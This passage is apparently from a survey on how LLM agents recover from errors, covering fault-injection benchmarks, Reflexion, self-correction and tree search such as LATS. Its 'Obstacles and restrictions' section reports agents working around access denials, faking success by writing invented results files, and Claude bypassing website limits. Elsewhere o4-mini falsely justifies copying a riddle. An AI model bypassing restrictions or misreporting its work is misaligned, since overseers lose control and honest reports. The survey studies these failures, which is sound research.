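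Exact repetition, a frequent problem in the 2022 ReAct experiments, was rare in Kraishan's trials. After a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, depending on the fault, but nearly always changed the arguments.

### Agents' own errors

A planted fault usually leaves the environment unchanged, but an agent's own error may change something that the agent then has to undo, often after receiving a success message.

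To study such errors, Dokme and colleagues had ten open-weight models attempt tasks in three environments: BFCL, AppWorld (a set of simulated personal apps), and τ²-bench, where the agent serves simulated customers of a phone company or a bank. They selected 129 errors from 4,568 attempts and restored the environment to its state immediately after each one. Twelve models took over from that point, with the earlier conversation in their context. Each model continued under four conditions: without help, with a notice that an earlier action had been a mistake, with the location of the mistake, and with a plan for repairing it.

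A recovery counted as complete if the agent undid the error, left protected information intact and finished the task. In τ²-bench, the agent also had to follow company policy and tell the customer about the error. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best results, but it ran only on the 75 errors from BFCL and τ²-bench, while most of the other models also ran on those from AppWorld.

Results from Dokme and colleagues, in per cent of runs:

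| Help given | GPT-6.1 Sol: error corrected | GPT-6.1 Sol: complete recovery | All models: error corrected | All models: complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Notice of a mistake | 21 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| Location of the mistake | 27 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Repair plan | 43 | 27 | 11 | 5 |

The notice completes the second stage of recovery for the agent, which brings d in the calculation above close to 1, but the recovery rate hardly changes. For most of these models, the main difficulty was therefore working out what to do about such errors. GPT-6.1 Sol was a partial exception, since its rate of complete recovery on τ²-bench rose with each kind of help, from 21% to 24%, 29% and 34%.

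These figures may understate what agents can do. GPT-6.1 Sol ran with low reasoning effort, and the errors came from the ten open-weight models' attempts, so most agents were repairing another model's mistake. The experiment doesn't show whether agents find their own errors easier to understand or are more likely to repeat the reasoning that produced them.

Dokme and colleagues also show why task success is a poor measure of recovery. In AppWorld, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original error in place, including some that left a duplicate payment. In τ²-bench, Llama 3.3 70B corrected ten errors with the help of a plan but never went on to meet the customer's original request.

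An agent may undo a successful repair. Agents with a repair plan corrected the error in 84 BFCL runs but later undid the correction in 13 of them. In a separate test, the program made the correction itself, and the agent undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs. Checking therefore belongs among the stages, and an agent may need to check again at the end.

Some errors cannot be repaired. Dokme and colleagues examined 30 of the BFCL attempts state by state and identified nine errors for which they could say exactly when repair became impossible. In all nine, this happened as soon as the agent took the erroneous action, so it could have prevented the damage only by foreseeing it.

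### Advice and how it reaches the model

One possible remedy for agents that don't know what to do after an error is to tell them. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested this with agents that had to read files, create an issue and write a report in GitLab, a platform for software projects. The main experiment had 1,944 planned runs with three older models, and some of the runs had no fault. When an agent tried to finish too early, the program either listed the unfinished steps and gave advice, or sent a neutral reminder that the agent could take one more turn.

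Advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate by 8.33 percentage points compared with the reminder. GPT-4.1 mini showed no difference and GPT-4.1 gained 1.06 points, but both comparisons are inconclusive because of missing outcomes. In a separate experiment, advice lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate by 7.91 points.

In all 20 cases where GPT-4o mini succeeded with the reminder but failed with the advice, GitLab had appeared to impose a rate limit of one or five seconds. The agent still had its tools, but it made no further calls and reported the task as incomplete. The advice ended with an instruction to do this if a required step remained blocked. Gupta could not establish that this instruction caused the failures, but it is a plausible cause, because the agent only needed to wait and try again.

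A simple rule in the program, automatically retrying a failed operation once, dealt well with the same problem. In an earlier experiment with rate limits, GPT-4o mini fully succeeded in 21 of 48 runs without the rule and 46 with it. The neutral reminder worked equally well.

Gupta later combined revised advice with information about which operations had taken effect. With this feedback, GPT-4o mini reached the correct final state in 82 of 96 runs, up from 72 with neutral feedback. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did not improve, because they already completed every recoverable case with a known outcome.

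The position of an error message in the context also affects how a model recovers. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested this in *Same Error, Different Recovery* with 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. An error normally reaches the model inside the tool's reply. When a temporary error arrived this way, five of the six models in the first study repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the program instead removed the failed call and described the error in a note next to the user's request, the same five almost always responded correctly.

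However, removing the failed call also made Llama 3.3 70B far less likely to stop after unrecoverable errors. The model correctly stopped after 95% of these errors when it saw the ordinary tool reply, but after only 2% when Woo and colleagues replaced the failed call with a note that retrying would not help. When they kept the failed call and put the same note after it in a new user message, the model stopped every time.

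This last arrangement raised success on ToolMaze's explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models of 32 to 70 billion. It had no measurable effect on Kraishan's tasks. The program had to infer the kind of error from its wording and gave the correct advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. A second program that knew the kind of each error did better still, with gains of 16.8 and 18.5 points. Advice seems to help most when it correctly identifies the kind of error, and advice to stop can do harm when waiting would be enough.

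### Why recovery rates differ so much

The benchmarks use the word "recovery" for quite different achievements.

| Study | Source of the error | What the agent must achieve | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Planted tool fault | Retry, find another route, or stop if there is none | 81.4% for temporary faults with an error message |
| Kraishan | Planted tool fault | Reach the same final state as in a fault-free run | 59.6% after a timeout |
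| Gupta | Planted tool fault | Correct issue and report, required checks, valid final message | 65.7% for GPT-4o mini with a neutral reminder |
| Dokme and colleagues | Agents' own errors | Undo the error and finish the task, and tell the customer if there is one | 16% for GPT-6.1 Sol without help |

Strict scoring explains only a small part of the low figures in *SecondChance*. Without help, GPT-6.1 Sol corrected 21% of the errors and recovered completely from 16%, so the additional requirements for complete recovery lowered its score by five percentage points. In most of the runs without complete recovery, it never corrected the error.

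The choice of cases matters more. Of the 75 errors that GPT-6.1 Sol faced, Dokme and colleagues had demonstrated a fix for 37. The others were impossible to fix or had no known fix. With a repair plan, the model fully recovered from 20 errors, which is 27% of all 75 but 54% of the 37 with a known fix. Gupta's figure likewise includes runs without a fault and runs that no agent could complete.

Kraishan's 59.6% needs a different correction because the models' outputs vary even without faults. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so by comparison a timeout had very little effect.

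One way to allow for impossible cases is to compare an agent with the best possible agent under the same faults. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, define expected recovery regret as

ERR(π) = E[L(π) − L(π*)]

where L is the total loss from failed steps and their cost, π is the agent's policy and π* is the best policy. An agent then loses nothing by failing where every agent would fail. In practice nobody knows the best policy, so Vuddanti and Chittiprolu substitute the best of the recovery methods they tested. The result therefore depends on which methods they included.

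### Obstacles and restrictions

Recovery is desirable when an agent meets an unintended obstacle, such as a timeout or a broken tool. But an agent should respect a restriction that someone has set on purpose, such as a permission it lacks or a fee it has no authority to pay, even when it knows a way around it. Inside the loop, the two can look much the same because both reach the model as a failed call.

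ToolMaze counts switching to an equivalent tool as recovery from any permanent fault. These faults include "Tool Not Found", "Access Forbidden", "Account Suspended" and "Unavailable For Legal Reasons". Switching may be harmless if the agent is free to use both tools, but the score doesn't show whether the agent considered this or simply tried the next tool on the list.

Woo and colleagues score permission errors differently, counting it as correct to stop and tell the user. They gave a coding agent six tasks that required data from a service that refused access. With the ordinary error message, the agent reported the problem in 67% of runs with Qwen3-8B and 50% with Qwen3-32B. In the other runs, it wrote a results file, which it must have made up. With the added note, it reported the problem in all 12 runs after a single request. The test is small, but it shows that an agent can respond to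 a refusal by faking success as well as by trying to get around it.

In one of Gupta's conditions, the agent loses a permission partway through the task and can't complete it. Gupta notes that stopping and reporting the denial may be appropriate, but the run still counts as a failure in the success rate.

The problem also occurs outside benchmarks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions it should not have on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

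An agent that works around a restriction would score well on the scales for variety of means and recovery. An experimenter could distinguish recovering from faults from respecting restrictions by running the same task twice, once with a broken tool and once with a tool that denies access, with the same alternative route available both times. If the denial is meant to cover the data as well as the tool, the agent should take the alternative only when the tool is broken. If the message doesn't make clear whether the data is covered, the agent can ask the user.

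## Reflexion: retrying with written self-criticism

In a basic act-observe loop, an agent can't recover once the attempt is over. Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023) restarts the task after a failure and gives the agent a short written diagnosis of what went wrong.

### The algorithm

Reflexion has three components. The actor is an agent in its own right, such as a ReAct loop, and its attempt number t produces a trajectory τₜ. The evaluator, Mₑ, turns the trajectory into a score:

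rₜ = Mₑ(τₜ)

If the score counts as a failure, the reflection model, Mᵣ, writes a diagnosis based on the trajectory, the score and any earlier diagnoses:

dₜ = Mᵣ(τₜ, rₜ, memory)

The program adds the diagnosis to the memory and drops the oldest if the memory is full. The memory holds up to three diagnoses in ALFWorld and HotpotQA and one in the programming tests. The program then resets the environment and runs the actor again with the memory in its context. The cycle ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the program reaches its limit on attempts.

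Shinn and colleagues call this "verbal reinforcement learning". Ordinary reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters in response to rewards, whereas Reflexion changes only the text the model receives. The score may show only success or failure, not which of thirty actions was the mistake. The reflection model has to infer that from the trajectory, and the algorithm doesn't check its conclusion.

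The actor needs a failure signal from outside itself. In HotpotQA the signal comes from the stored answers, and in programming it comes from up to six tests that the model writes. ALFWorld reports only that a task is complete, so Shinn and colleagues added a rule that declares failure when the agent gets the same response to the same action for more than three cycles or takes more than 30 actions. They also tried using a language model as the judge.

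The other requirement is being able to restart the task. ALFWorld puts every object back in its original place, so what the agent learned about the room in one attempt still holds in the next. An agent that has emailed the wrong customer can't undo that by restarting.

### The two attempts with the mug

In the first attempt at "examine the mug with the desklamp", the agent checks the drawers and then goes to desk 1, where the observation lists both a desklamp and a mug. It takes the mug, writes that it now needs to find a desklamp, and decides to start with desk 1. It is already there, so the command returns "Nothing happens". The agent then goes to desk 2, which has no lamp, writes that it has found a desklamp, and tries twice to switch it on. The attempt fails.

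The agent made two clear mistakes. It overlooked the lamp on desk 1 and later imagined one on desk 2. Taking the mug first was correct, because the task requires holding the mug while using the lamp. When the attempt ended, the agent needed only two more commands to finish the task, one to return to desk 1 and one to use the lamp.

The reflection gives a different explanation, in which the model writes that it should have looked for the desklamp before the mug. The reflection also includes the lamp's location, desk 1, and a plan to go there first next time.

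In the second attempt, the agent goes to desk 1, takes the mug and turns on the lamp. It acts on the two objects in the same order as before, so the advice about order has no visible effect. The remembered location probably helps, since the agent skips the drawers and stays at the desk.

A single pair of attempts can't establish this, because an agent retrying without a reflection might also have noticed the lamp. An experimenter could give the agent only the lamp's location on some second attempts and only the advice about order on others. If the location alone helped as much as the whole reflection, the benefit would come from a fact about the room rather than from self-criticism.

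Shinn and colleagues give a HotpotQA example in which the agent also succeeded without following the advice in its reflection. The question was which role in the comedy series *'Allo 'Allo!* made an actor from the film *Grown-Ups* famous. In the failed attempt, the agent looked up Gorden Kaye, who played the main character in the series but was not in the film. In its reflection, the agent advised itself to search for Kaye. In the successful attempt, it searched instead for Sam Kelly, who was in the film, and found the right role.

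### Results from 2023

With GPT-3 as the model and the simple rule as the evaluator, Reflexion completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 attempts. A task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The comparison agent could also retry, but without reflections. It stopped improving between the sixth and seventh attempts, and Shinn and colleagues reported a 22-percentage-point advantage for Reflexion. Because both agents could retry, this comparison is fairer than one with a single ReAct attempt, although Reflexion still used extra computation to write its reflections.

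On 100 HotpotQA questions, Reflexion raised the ReAct agent's score with GPT-4 from 39% to 51%. In a separate test, the model received the relevant Wikipedia passages and did not have to search. Showing the model its last failed trajectory helped, and adding a written reflection improved the score by a further 8 points. The comparison agents, which had neither the reflection nor the old trajectory, never solved a question on a later attempt after failing it on the first, even though their outputs were partly random.

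The programming results were mixed. MBPP, like HumanEval, is a collection of short programming problems.

| Test | One answer from GPT-4, % correct | Reflexion, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1 | 91.0 |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest problems) | 60.0 | 68.0 |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9 | 75.4 |
| 40 hard Leetcode problems, Python | 7.5 | 15.0 |

Shinn and colleagues attribute the drop on MBPP Python to poor tests. Programs that passed the model's own tests were still wrong 16.3% of the time on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. But accepting a wrong program only ends the retries early, which shouldn't push the score below that of a single answer. The score may have dropped because the agent spoiled correct programs while trying to fix them, since 59% of the MBPP Python programs that failed the model's own tests were correct.

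On WebShop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts at 100 shopping tasks because Reflexion showed no significant gain over ReAct. The model's reflections were unhelpful. The researchers suggest that WebShop requires more varied searches than the other tests because its search engine handles ambiguous requests badly. In ALFWorld, by contrast, the observations show the agent what it can do next.

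### What the Rust experiment separates

Shinn and colleagues removed parts of the design on the 50 hard Rust problems:

| Version | Tests written by the model | Written reflection | Correct, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | No | No | 60 |
| Reflection without tests | No | Yes | 52 |
| Tests without reflection | Yes | No | 60 |
| Full Reflexion | Yes | Yes | 68 |

Running the tests and trying again without a written diagnosis solved no more problems than a single answer, even though the tests showed that something had failed. Adding the reflection raised the number solved from 30 to 34, but a few lucky programs could account for much of that difference.

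Reflection without tests solved only 26. However, removing the tests also removed the rule for stopping, so the agent had to keep revising through every round, even after it had written a correct program. The lower score therefore combines the effects of reflecting without evidence and being unable to stop.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that earlier gains from self-correction depended on using the correct answer to decide when to stop. When their program did this, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 49% to 59% on HotpotQA, and GPT-3.5's rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. CommonSenseQA is multiple-choice, so even random guessing would eventually succeed if the program rejected every wrong answer.

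The models then reviewed their own answers for two rounds without the oracle. GPT-4 fell from 49% to 43% on HotpotQA and from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. GPT-3.5 fell to 41.8% on CommonSenseQA. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, so asking the model to review its answer may have encouraged it to switch.

A short calculation shows why self-correction can do harm. Let a be the share of first answers that are correct, f the probability that a review fixes a wrong answer, and c the probability that it spoils a correct one. Accuracy after the review is

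a(1 − c) + (1 − a)f

so the review helps only if

f / c > a / (1 − a)

An oracle sets c to zero, so accuracy can't fall. Without one, a model that starts at 95.5% accuracy must be more than 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a correct one for its accuracy to rise. Self-correction becomes harder to justify as the first answers improve, unless the model also gets better at leaving correct answers alone.

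Training can teach a model to fix more answers than it spoils. In *REIN* (2026), a model trained to reflect fixed 82 of 747 wrong drafts and spoiled 22 of 2,454 correct ones. Correct drafts outnumbered wrong ones by 3.3 to 1, so to break even the model had to be 3.3 times as likely to fix a wrong draft as to spoil a correct one. It was about 12 times as likely. The net gain was 60 correct answers out of 3,201, or about two percentage points. This is evidence against the claim that models can't correct themselves at all, but the gain is much smaller than those with an oracle.

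A separate objection is that the tokens Reflexion uses may be better spent on repeated sampling, which means answering the same question several times and taking the most common answer. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared self-correction with repeated sampling at an equal number of generated tokens, using two mathematics benchmarks and three open models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The smallest model judged its own answer correct every time, so Reflexion never retried. When Mirzaei forced a retry, Reflexion was still significantly worse than repeated sampling at 7 billion parameters. No method that had the model inspect its own output did better than repeated sampling at any model size, given the same number of tokens.

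These results apply most directly to small models and short answers. Majority voting is easy when a program can count identical answers such as "42", but it can't simply be applied to five different sequences of actions. The results also don't rule out Reflexion in programming or ALFWorld, where running code or acting in a room gives the model information it did not have when it began.

Asking a model to reflect may not change its behaviour. In a pilot with 60 problems, *ReFlect* (2026) found that reflections were mostly stock phrases such as "no contradictions with earlier steps". Reflection changed the course of no runs with Llama and only one with a Qwen model, where it replaced one wrong answer with another.

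A capable agent may already check its own work. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) tested a coding agent that sets up fluid simulations. The agent succeeded in 106 of 110 cases whether or not it was told to reflect on the files before running the solver. Both versions could see and repair solver errors, so the result doesn't show that the agent could do without outside feedback.

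### When the feedback identifies the error

A failure signal can be correct without showing the agent how to improve. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. The models had to invent such questions or adapt existing riddles without copying the published test.

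Only 59 of the 256 first items were valid. The models then explained their failures, wrote advice for themselves and tried again, which raised the average pass rate from 23% to 44%. Among the new attempts that still failed, 85% had the same kind of fault as before. Chance alone would have produced a rate of about 75%, because a few kinds of fault were very common, so the models repeated their mistakes only about 11 percentage points more often than chance would predict.

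Asking the models to replace the failed items worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. A full explanation of the fault did better, producing roughly one extra valid item on average. In one case, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads. To justify this under the rule against copying, it wrongly stated that the riddle was not part of the test, and it made the same choice with the same justification on the next attempt.

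More specific feedback can make reflection much more useful. In *DecompGym*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) had 12 recent models write programs for optimisation problems, such as cutting ordered lengths from as few pieces of stock as possible. The programs had to use a prescribed method. When a first attempt failed, the model either started afresh or retried with its old program and a written diagnosis. One retry with reflection fixed 94 of the 119 failures, compared with 67 for a fresh start. By the tenth attempt, reflection had fixed 117 and fresh starts had fixed 110.

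Reflection's success depended heavily on how specific the evaluator's feedback was. When a judge rejected the method and explained the defect, the next attempt with reflection succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When the evaluator reported only that the solution was not good enough, reflection repaired 25 of 64 failures.

In one cutting problem, Claude Sonnet 5 found a solution with 87 pieces, which is the minimum, but its program reported the solution as optimal without proving it. The model made this mistake in all ten attempts when it started from scratch each time, but when given the judge's explanation, it added the missing check on its second attempt.

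This model accounts for most of reflection's early advantage. If unproven claims of this kind had counted as passes, reflection would have led by 8 cases instead of 27 after the second attempt. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the diagnosis from that of the old program, since the agent received both. Even so, a retry is more likely to work when the agent knows which part to change.

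Two other experiments varied the information directly. In *SRPO* (2026), reflections written for one mathematics problem gave no advantage on another, even though the format was the same. In *REFLEX* (2026), a language model developed controllers for a simulated swinging arm, with a second model as critic. When the critic received correct evidence about the controller's behaviour, the system reached its target after 5.5 calls on average, compared with 10.3 without a critic and 14.7 when the critic received shuffled evidence. With only ten runs per condition, it is uncertain whether a critic with shuffled evidence is worse than none, but the benefit of criticism evidently depended on accurate evidence.

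### Reflection against a plain retry

Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent replication in *VRL-Bench*. They gave agents up to six attempts at each task, with or without reflections, and used the same first attempt for both conditions. They used 100 WebShop tasks and MiniWoB, a set of short tasks on small web pages.

Tasks solved within six attempts, in per cent:

| Model | MiniWoB, plain retry | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, plain retry | WebShop, Reflexion |
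|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 45 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 39 | 55 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 50 | 46 |

Reflexion did better in four of the six comparisons and worse in two. It gained 16 points with GPT-5.4 nano, so its failure on WebShop in 2023 was not inherent in the design. A newer model doesn't guarantee a gain, though, since Reflexion did worse with GLM-4.7-FlashX.

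The resets also differed. WebShop repeated the same request in the same shop, so facts about particular products in a reflection remained useful. MiniWoB gave the agent a new instance of the same type of task, so an answer or location from the previous attempt might no longer apply. Reflection had smaller effects on MiniWoB, ranging from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 3.4. This is consistent with the mug example, although the higher starting scores also left less room for improvement.

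Bai and colleagues also repeated the ALFWorld and HotpotQA experiments with GPT-4o mini. After six attempts at the 134 ALFWorld tasks, the agent had solved 76.1% with reflections and 74.6% without them. After five attempts at 100 HotpotQA questions, it had answered 49% correctly with reflections and 50% without them. Retrying without reflections worked much better than Shinn and colleagues' results had suggested. It recovered 14 of the HotpotQA questions the agent had first got wrong, whereas they had reported no such recoveries.

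The totals were similar, but the agents solved partly different tasks. In ALFWorld, agents solved 15 tasks only with reflections and 13 only without them. Hiding the reflections from the actor before a random quarter of the retries gave the best result, 81.3%. Occasionally retrying without the reflections may help an agent abandon a mistaken diagnosis.

Bai and colleagues built on this idea with a scheduler that prompts the model to list several approaches and divide the remaining attempts among them. After one failed make-up purchase, the model allotted three attempts to a different product and two to rechecking the first product's options. The scheduler beat a plain retry in all six settings in the table, by 1.6 to 17 percentage points, though the two gains with GLM-4.7-FlashX could be due to chance.

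### Keeping lessons for other tasks

Reflexion keeps its diagnoses only while the agent is retrying one task, while later systems store lessons for use on other tasks. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes how ExpeL extracts lessons from both successes and failures, and how Agent Workflow Memory turns past trajectories into reusable procedures. As such collections grow, they become hard to check, and their texts may become outdated, redundant or contradictory.

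*REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal et al., 2026) measured how much stored experience helps coding agents, using 99 software bugs, most of which had a related solved case from the same project. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate was 23.2% both without memory and with a summary of the correct related case. With a full transcript of that case, it was 24.2%. Finding a relevant experience was therefore not enough to make it useful.

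A shorter document, organised by how the earlier agent located, understood, fixed and checked the bug, worked somewhat better. The full system also showed the agent the earlier code changes, but only after one of its own checks failed, and then removed them from the context. Over three runs, it solved 27.6% of the tasks, compared with 24.9% without memory. That difference could be due to chance, but the system also cut costs by 17%. When the earlier code changes stayed in the context, the success rate fell to 24.9%.

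The effect also depended on the model. In single runs with five models, the document improved the three weaker models by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points. The two strongest models lost 2.0 to 9.1 points under every form of memory tested. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the old solution distracts a strong agent that would have found the bug on its own. These memories came from solved cases, so the losses don't directly show what happens when a strong agent reads about its own failures. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents did not consistently learn from their own failures across environments.

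Lessons can also be trained into the model's parameters. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared successful and failed runs in 557 simulated environments and extracted 1,170 rules for recovering from errors. They used the rules to produce successful recoveries, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on those recoveries, mostly with the rules removed. The trained model averaged 58.6 on five tests of tool use. The original model scored 40.2, or 44.7 with Reflexion's prompts. But another model of the same size, trained in simulated environments without these lessons, reached 53.6, so much of the gain probably came from general practice with tools.

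### Recovery, variety and lookahead across attempts

Reflexion mainly helps with recovery. It lets an agent reach the goal after an attempt has failed completely, but the agent needs a diagnosis, a reset and another full attempt. This can be wasteful, as in the mug task, where the agent could have recovered without a reset by walking back to desk 1. Moving the reflection inside the attempt may not be enough to solve this. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested that change and found little or no gain over ReAct.

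Reflexion can widen or narrow the range of approaches an agent tries. A reflection can steer the agent away from an approach that failed, but a wrong diagnosis can also keep it from trying one that would work. Bai and colleagues tested five policies for showing reflections, from always to never. The best single policy recovered 33 of the 58 ALFWorld tasks that failed at first, while all five together recovered 49, so no single policy found every approach that the same model could find.

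Reflexion can give the actor information that lets it look further ahead, although it doesn't make the actor consider more future steps. In the second mug attempt, the agent went first to the desk with the lamp. An experimenter could apply the earlier lookahead test by changing the lamp's location in the reflection. Even if the agent passed, its foresight would come from the failed attempt, so it would not have this advantage on its first attempt at a task.

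## Tree search by acting and resetting

After a failed attempt, a Reflexion agent restarts the whole task, even if it went wrong only near the end. In a tree search, the program can take the agent back to an earlier state and have it try a different action.

### Searching over thoughts

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applied search to a model's written reasoning. One test was the Game of 24, where the player combines four given numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. Each equation is one thought, and a state consists of the equations so far and the numbers still available.

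From each state, GPT-4 generates several next equations. It then rates whether the remaining numbers can still make 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program keeps the five best states and repeats the process. This is breadth-first search, which extends all surviving branches one step at a time. For small crosswords, Yao and colleagues used depth-first search, which follows one branch until it succeeds or looks hopeless and then backs up.

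On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 4% with a single chain of reasoning and 74% with the search. It solved only 49% when it sampled 100 chains per game and a game counted as solved if any chain was right. The search probably did better because about 60% of the chains went irreparably wrong in their first equation, and the search can discard such an equation before the model builds on it.

Abandoning a branch in this kind of search only means dropping some text. But the model receives no new information from outside, such as what is on desk 1, so the method suits problems that state everything the solver needs.

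*SGG-ReflAct* (Jung and Jung, 2026) tested a search of this kind in ALFWorld. Before the first action, the model wrote a plan of four subgoals, either directly or by searching over partial plans that it scored itself. The search needed up to 42 model calls, yet it lowered the success rate by 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points with all three models tested. Jung and Jung found that a useful plan has to name the operations a task requires. Telling the planner to include them helped, but more searching did not.

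### LATS: searching over actions

Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), from the paper by Zhou and colleagues, carries out the actions it considers. Each state in its tree contains the actions taken so far and the observations from the environment. LATS adapts Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm best known from Go-playing programs, and repeats six operations until the agent succeeds or the budget runs out. In the mug task, the operations could go as follows.

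In the first operation, selection, the program starts at the root of the tree, which is the state before the first action, and moves down through the most promising states until it reaches one with no children. At first the root is the only state, so the program selects it.

During expansion, the model samples several actions from the selected state, five in most of the experiments. For example, it might propose going to desk 1, desk 2, drawer 1, shelf 1 and the safe. The program carries out each action from that same state and adds the resulting states to the tree.

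Evaluation gives each new state a value:

V(s) = λ · LM(s) + (1 − λ) · SC(s)

LM(s) is the language model's score for how well the trajectory is going. SC(s) is higher for actions the model proposed more than once. The weight λ was 0.5 for HotpotQA and 0.8 for WebShop and programming. The model scores a state after receiving the observation, so desk 1, with its mug and lamp, should receive a high value.

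In the simulation step, the program continues from the state with the highest value, sampling and scoring further actions until the attempt ends. If the agent takes the mug and switches on the lamp, the task is complete and the search stops. But the agent might take the mug, overlook the lamp and go to desk 2, as the Reflexion agent did, and eventually run out of actions.

Backpropagation then uses the result to update the value of every state along that path. Finally, in reflection, the model writes a diagnosis of the failure, which the agent and the evaluator both receive in later rounds along with the failed trajectory. The program can now return to the state where the agent was at desk 1 holding the mug, and try the lamp.

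The word "simulation" is misleading for LATS. A Go program simulates a game in memory, without moving a stone on the board. LATS has no such internal model, so the agent has to actually pick up the mug, and the search is possible only if the program can reset the environment with the mug back in its place.

### Choosing which branch to continue

The selection rule has to balance branches that have done well against branches that the program has hardly tried. LATS uses a formula called UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees":

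UCT(s) = V(s) + w√(ln N(p) / N(s))

V(s) is the current value of state s, N(s) is the number of visits to it, and N(p) is the number of visits to its parent. The second term is a bonus for states with few visits, and the weight w sets its size. Zhou and colleagues used w = 1 in their main experiments.

Suppose the program has visited a parent 10 times. Child A has a value of 0.6 after 6 visits, and child B has a value of 0.5 after 3. B has the higher UCT score because of its larger bonus, so the program tries B. If that attempt earns a reward r of 0, the program updates B's value by the rule

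V(s) = (V_old(s) × (N(s) − 1) + r) / N(s)

where N(s) includes the new visit. B's new value is (0.5 × 3 + 0) / 4 = 0.375, and A now has the higher UCT score.

| | Value | Visits | Bonus | UCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before the attempt | 0.6 | 6 | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| B, before the attempt | 0.5 | 3 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| A, after B fails | 0.6 | 6 | 0.63 | 1.23 |
| B, after B fails | 0.375 | 4 | 0.77 | 1.15 |

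The program can still return to B after one failure. If A keeps returning 0.6, the program visits A twice more and then tries B again, because B's bonus has grown. With w below about 0.39, the program would have chosen A from the start. In experiments on HotpotQA, lowering w to 0.5 reduced the score from 0.63 to 0.55, while raising it to 2 made no difference.

### Results from 2023 and what the ablations isolate

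Zhou and colleagues tested LATS with GPT-3.5 on 100 HotpotQA questions, with oracle feedback on each submitted answer. The search could run up to 50 trajectories per question.

| Method | Share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.32 |
| ReAct, best-of-k | 0.38 |
| Reflexion | 0.51 |
| LATS | 0.63 |
| LATS without reflection | 0.58 |
| LATS with depth-first search | 0.42 |
| LATS without model-based scoring | 0.37 |

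Removing the model-based scores lowers performance the most, to 0.37, which is almost the same as best-of-k. The final reward alone gives the search little guidance, because a wrong answer earns 0 and a right one ends the search. Without the scores, the program can only identify branches that have failed, not promising states partway through an attempt.

The depth-first version still scores states and abandons low-scoring ones, but it has no UCT selection or backpropagation. A failure at the end of a branch therefore doesn't lower the value of the choices that led to it. The drop from 0.63 to 0.42 measures how much the search gains from using results to reconsider earlier decisions.

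The version without reflection removes only the written diagnoses and keeps the tree, scores and updates. It answers five fewer questions correctly out of 100, a difference that could be due to chance. Reflexion's gain over ReAct was much larger (0.19), and Zhou and colleagues suggest that search and reflection often help with the same questions.

LATS scored 0.62 even when the model answered from memory, without access to Wikipedia, so on this test acting in the environment contributed much less than searching with an oracle that confirms the right answer. With five children at each step, 50 LATS trajectories also use far more samples than 50 plain attempts. Giving ReAct 250 attempts raised its score only to 0.42, but that result alone isn't enough to tell whether repeated attempts explain such gains.

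On 50 WebShop tasks, LATS achieved an average score of 75.9, compared with 59.1 for best-of-k ReAct, but complete successes rose only from 32% to 38%, or by three tasks. The score gives partial credit, which backpropagation passes up the tree, leading the search towards products that meet most of the request. However, one wrong option prevents a complete success. An earlier fine-tuned model had a lower average score, 67.5, but more complete successes, at 45%.

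The gain also depended on the model. On HumanEval, LATS beat Reflexion 83.8% to 68.1% with GPT-3.5, but only 92.7% to 91.0% with GPT-4.

### Search on websites and in code

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to realistic websites, using WebArena and VisualWebArena, a companion benchmark with 910 tasks that require understanding images. The program uses best-first search, which always continues from the state with the highest score and doesn't count visits. It examines up to 20 states, at most five actions ahead, and then takes the agent to the best one found.

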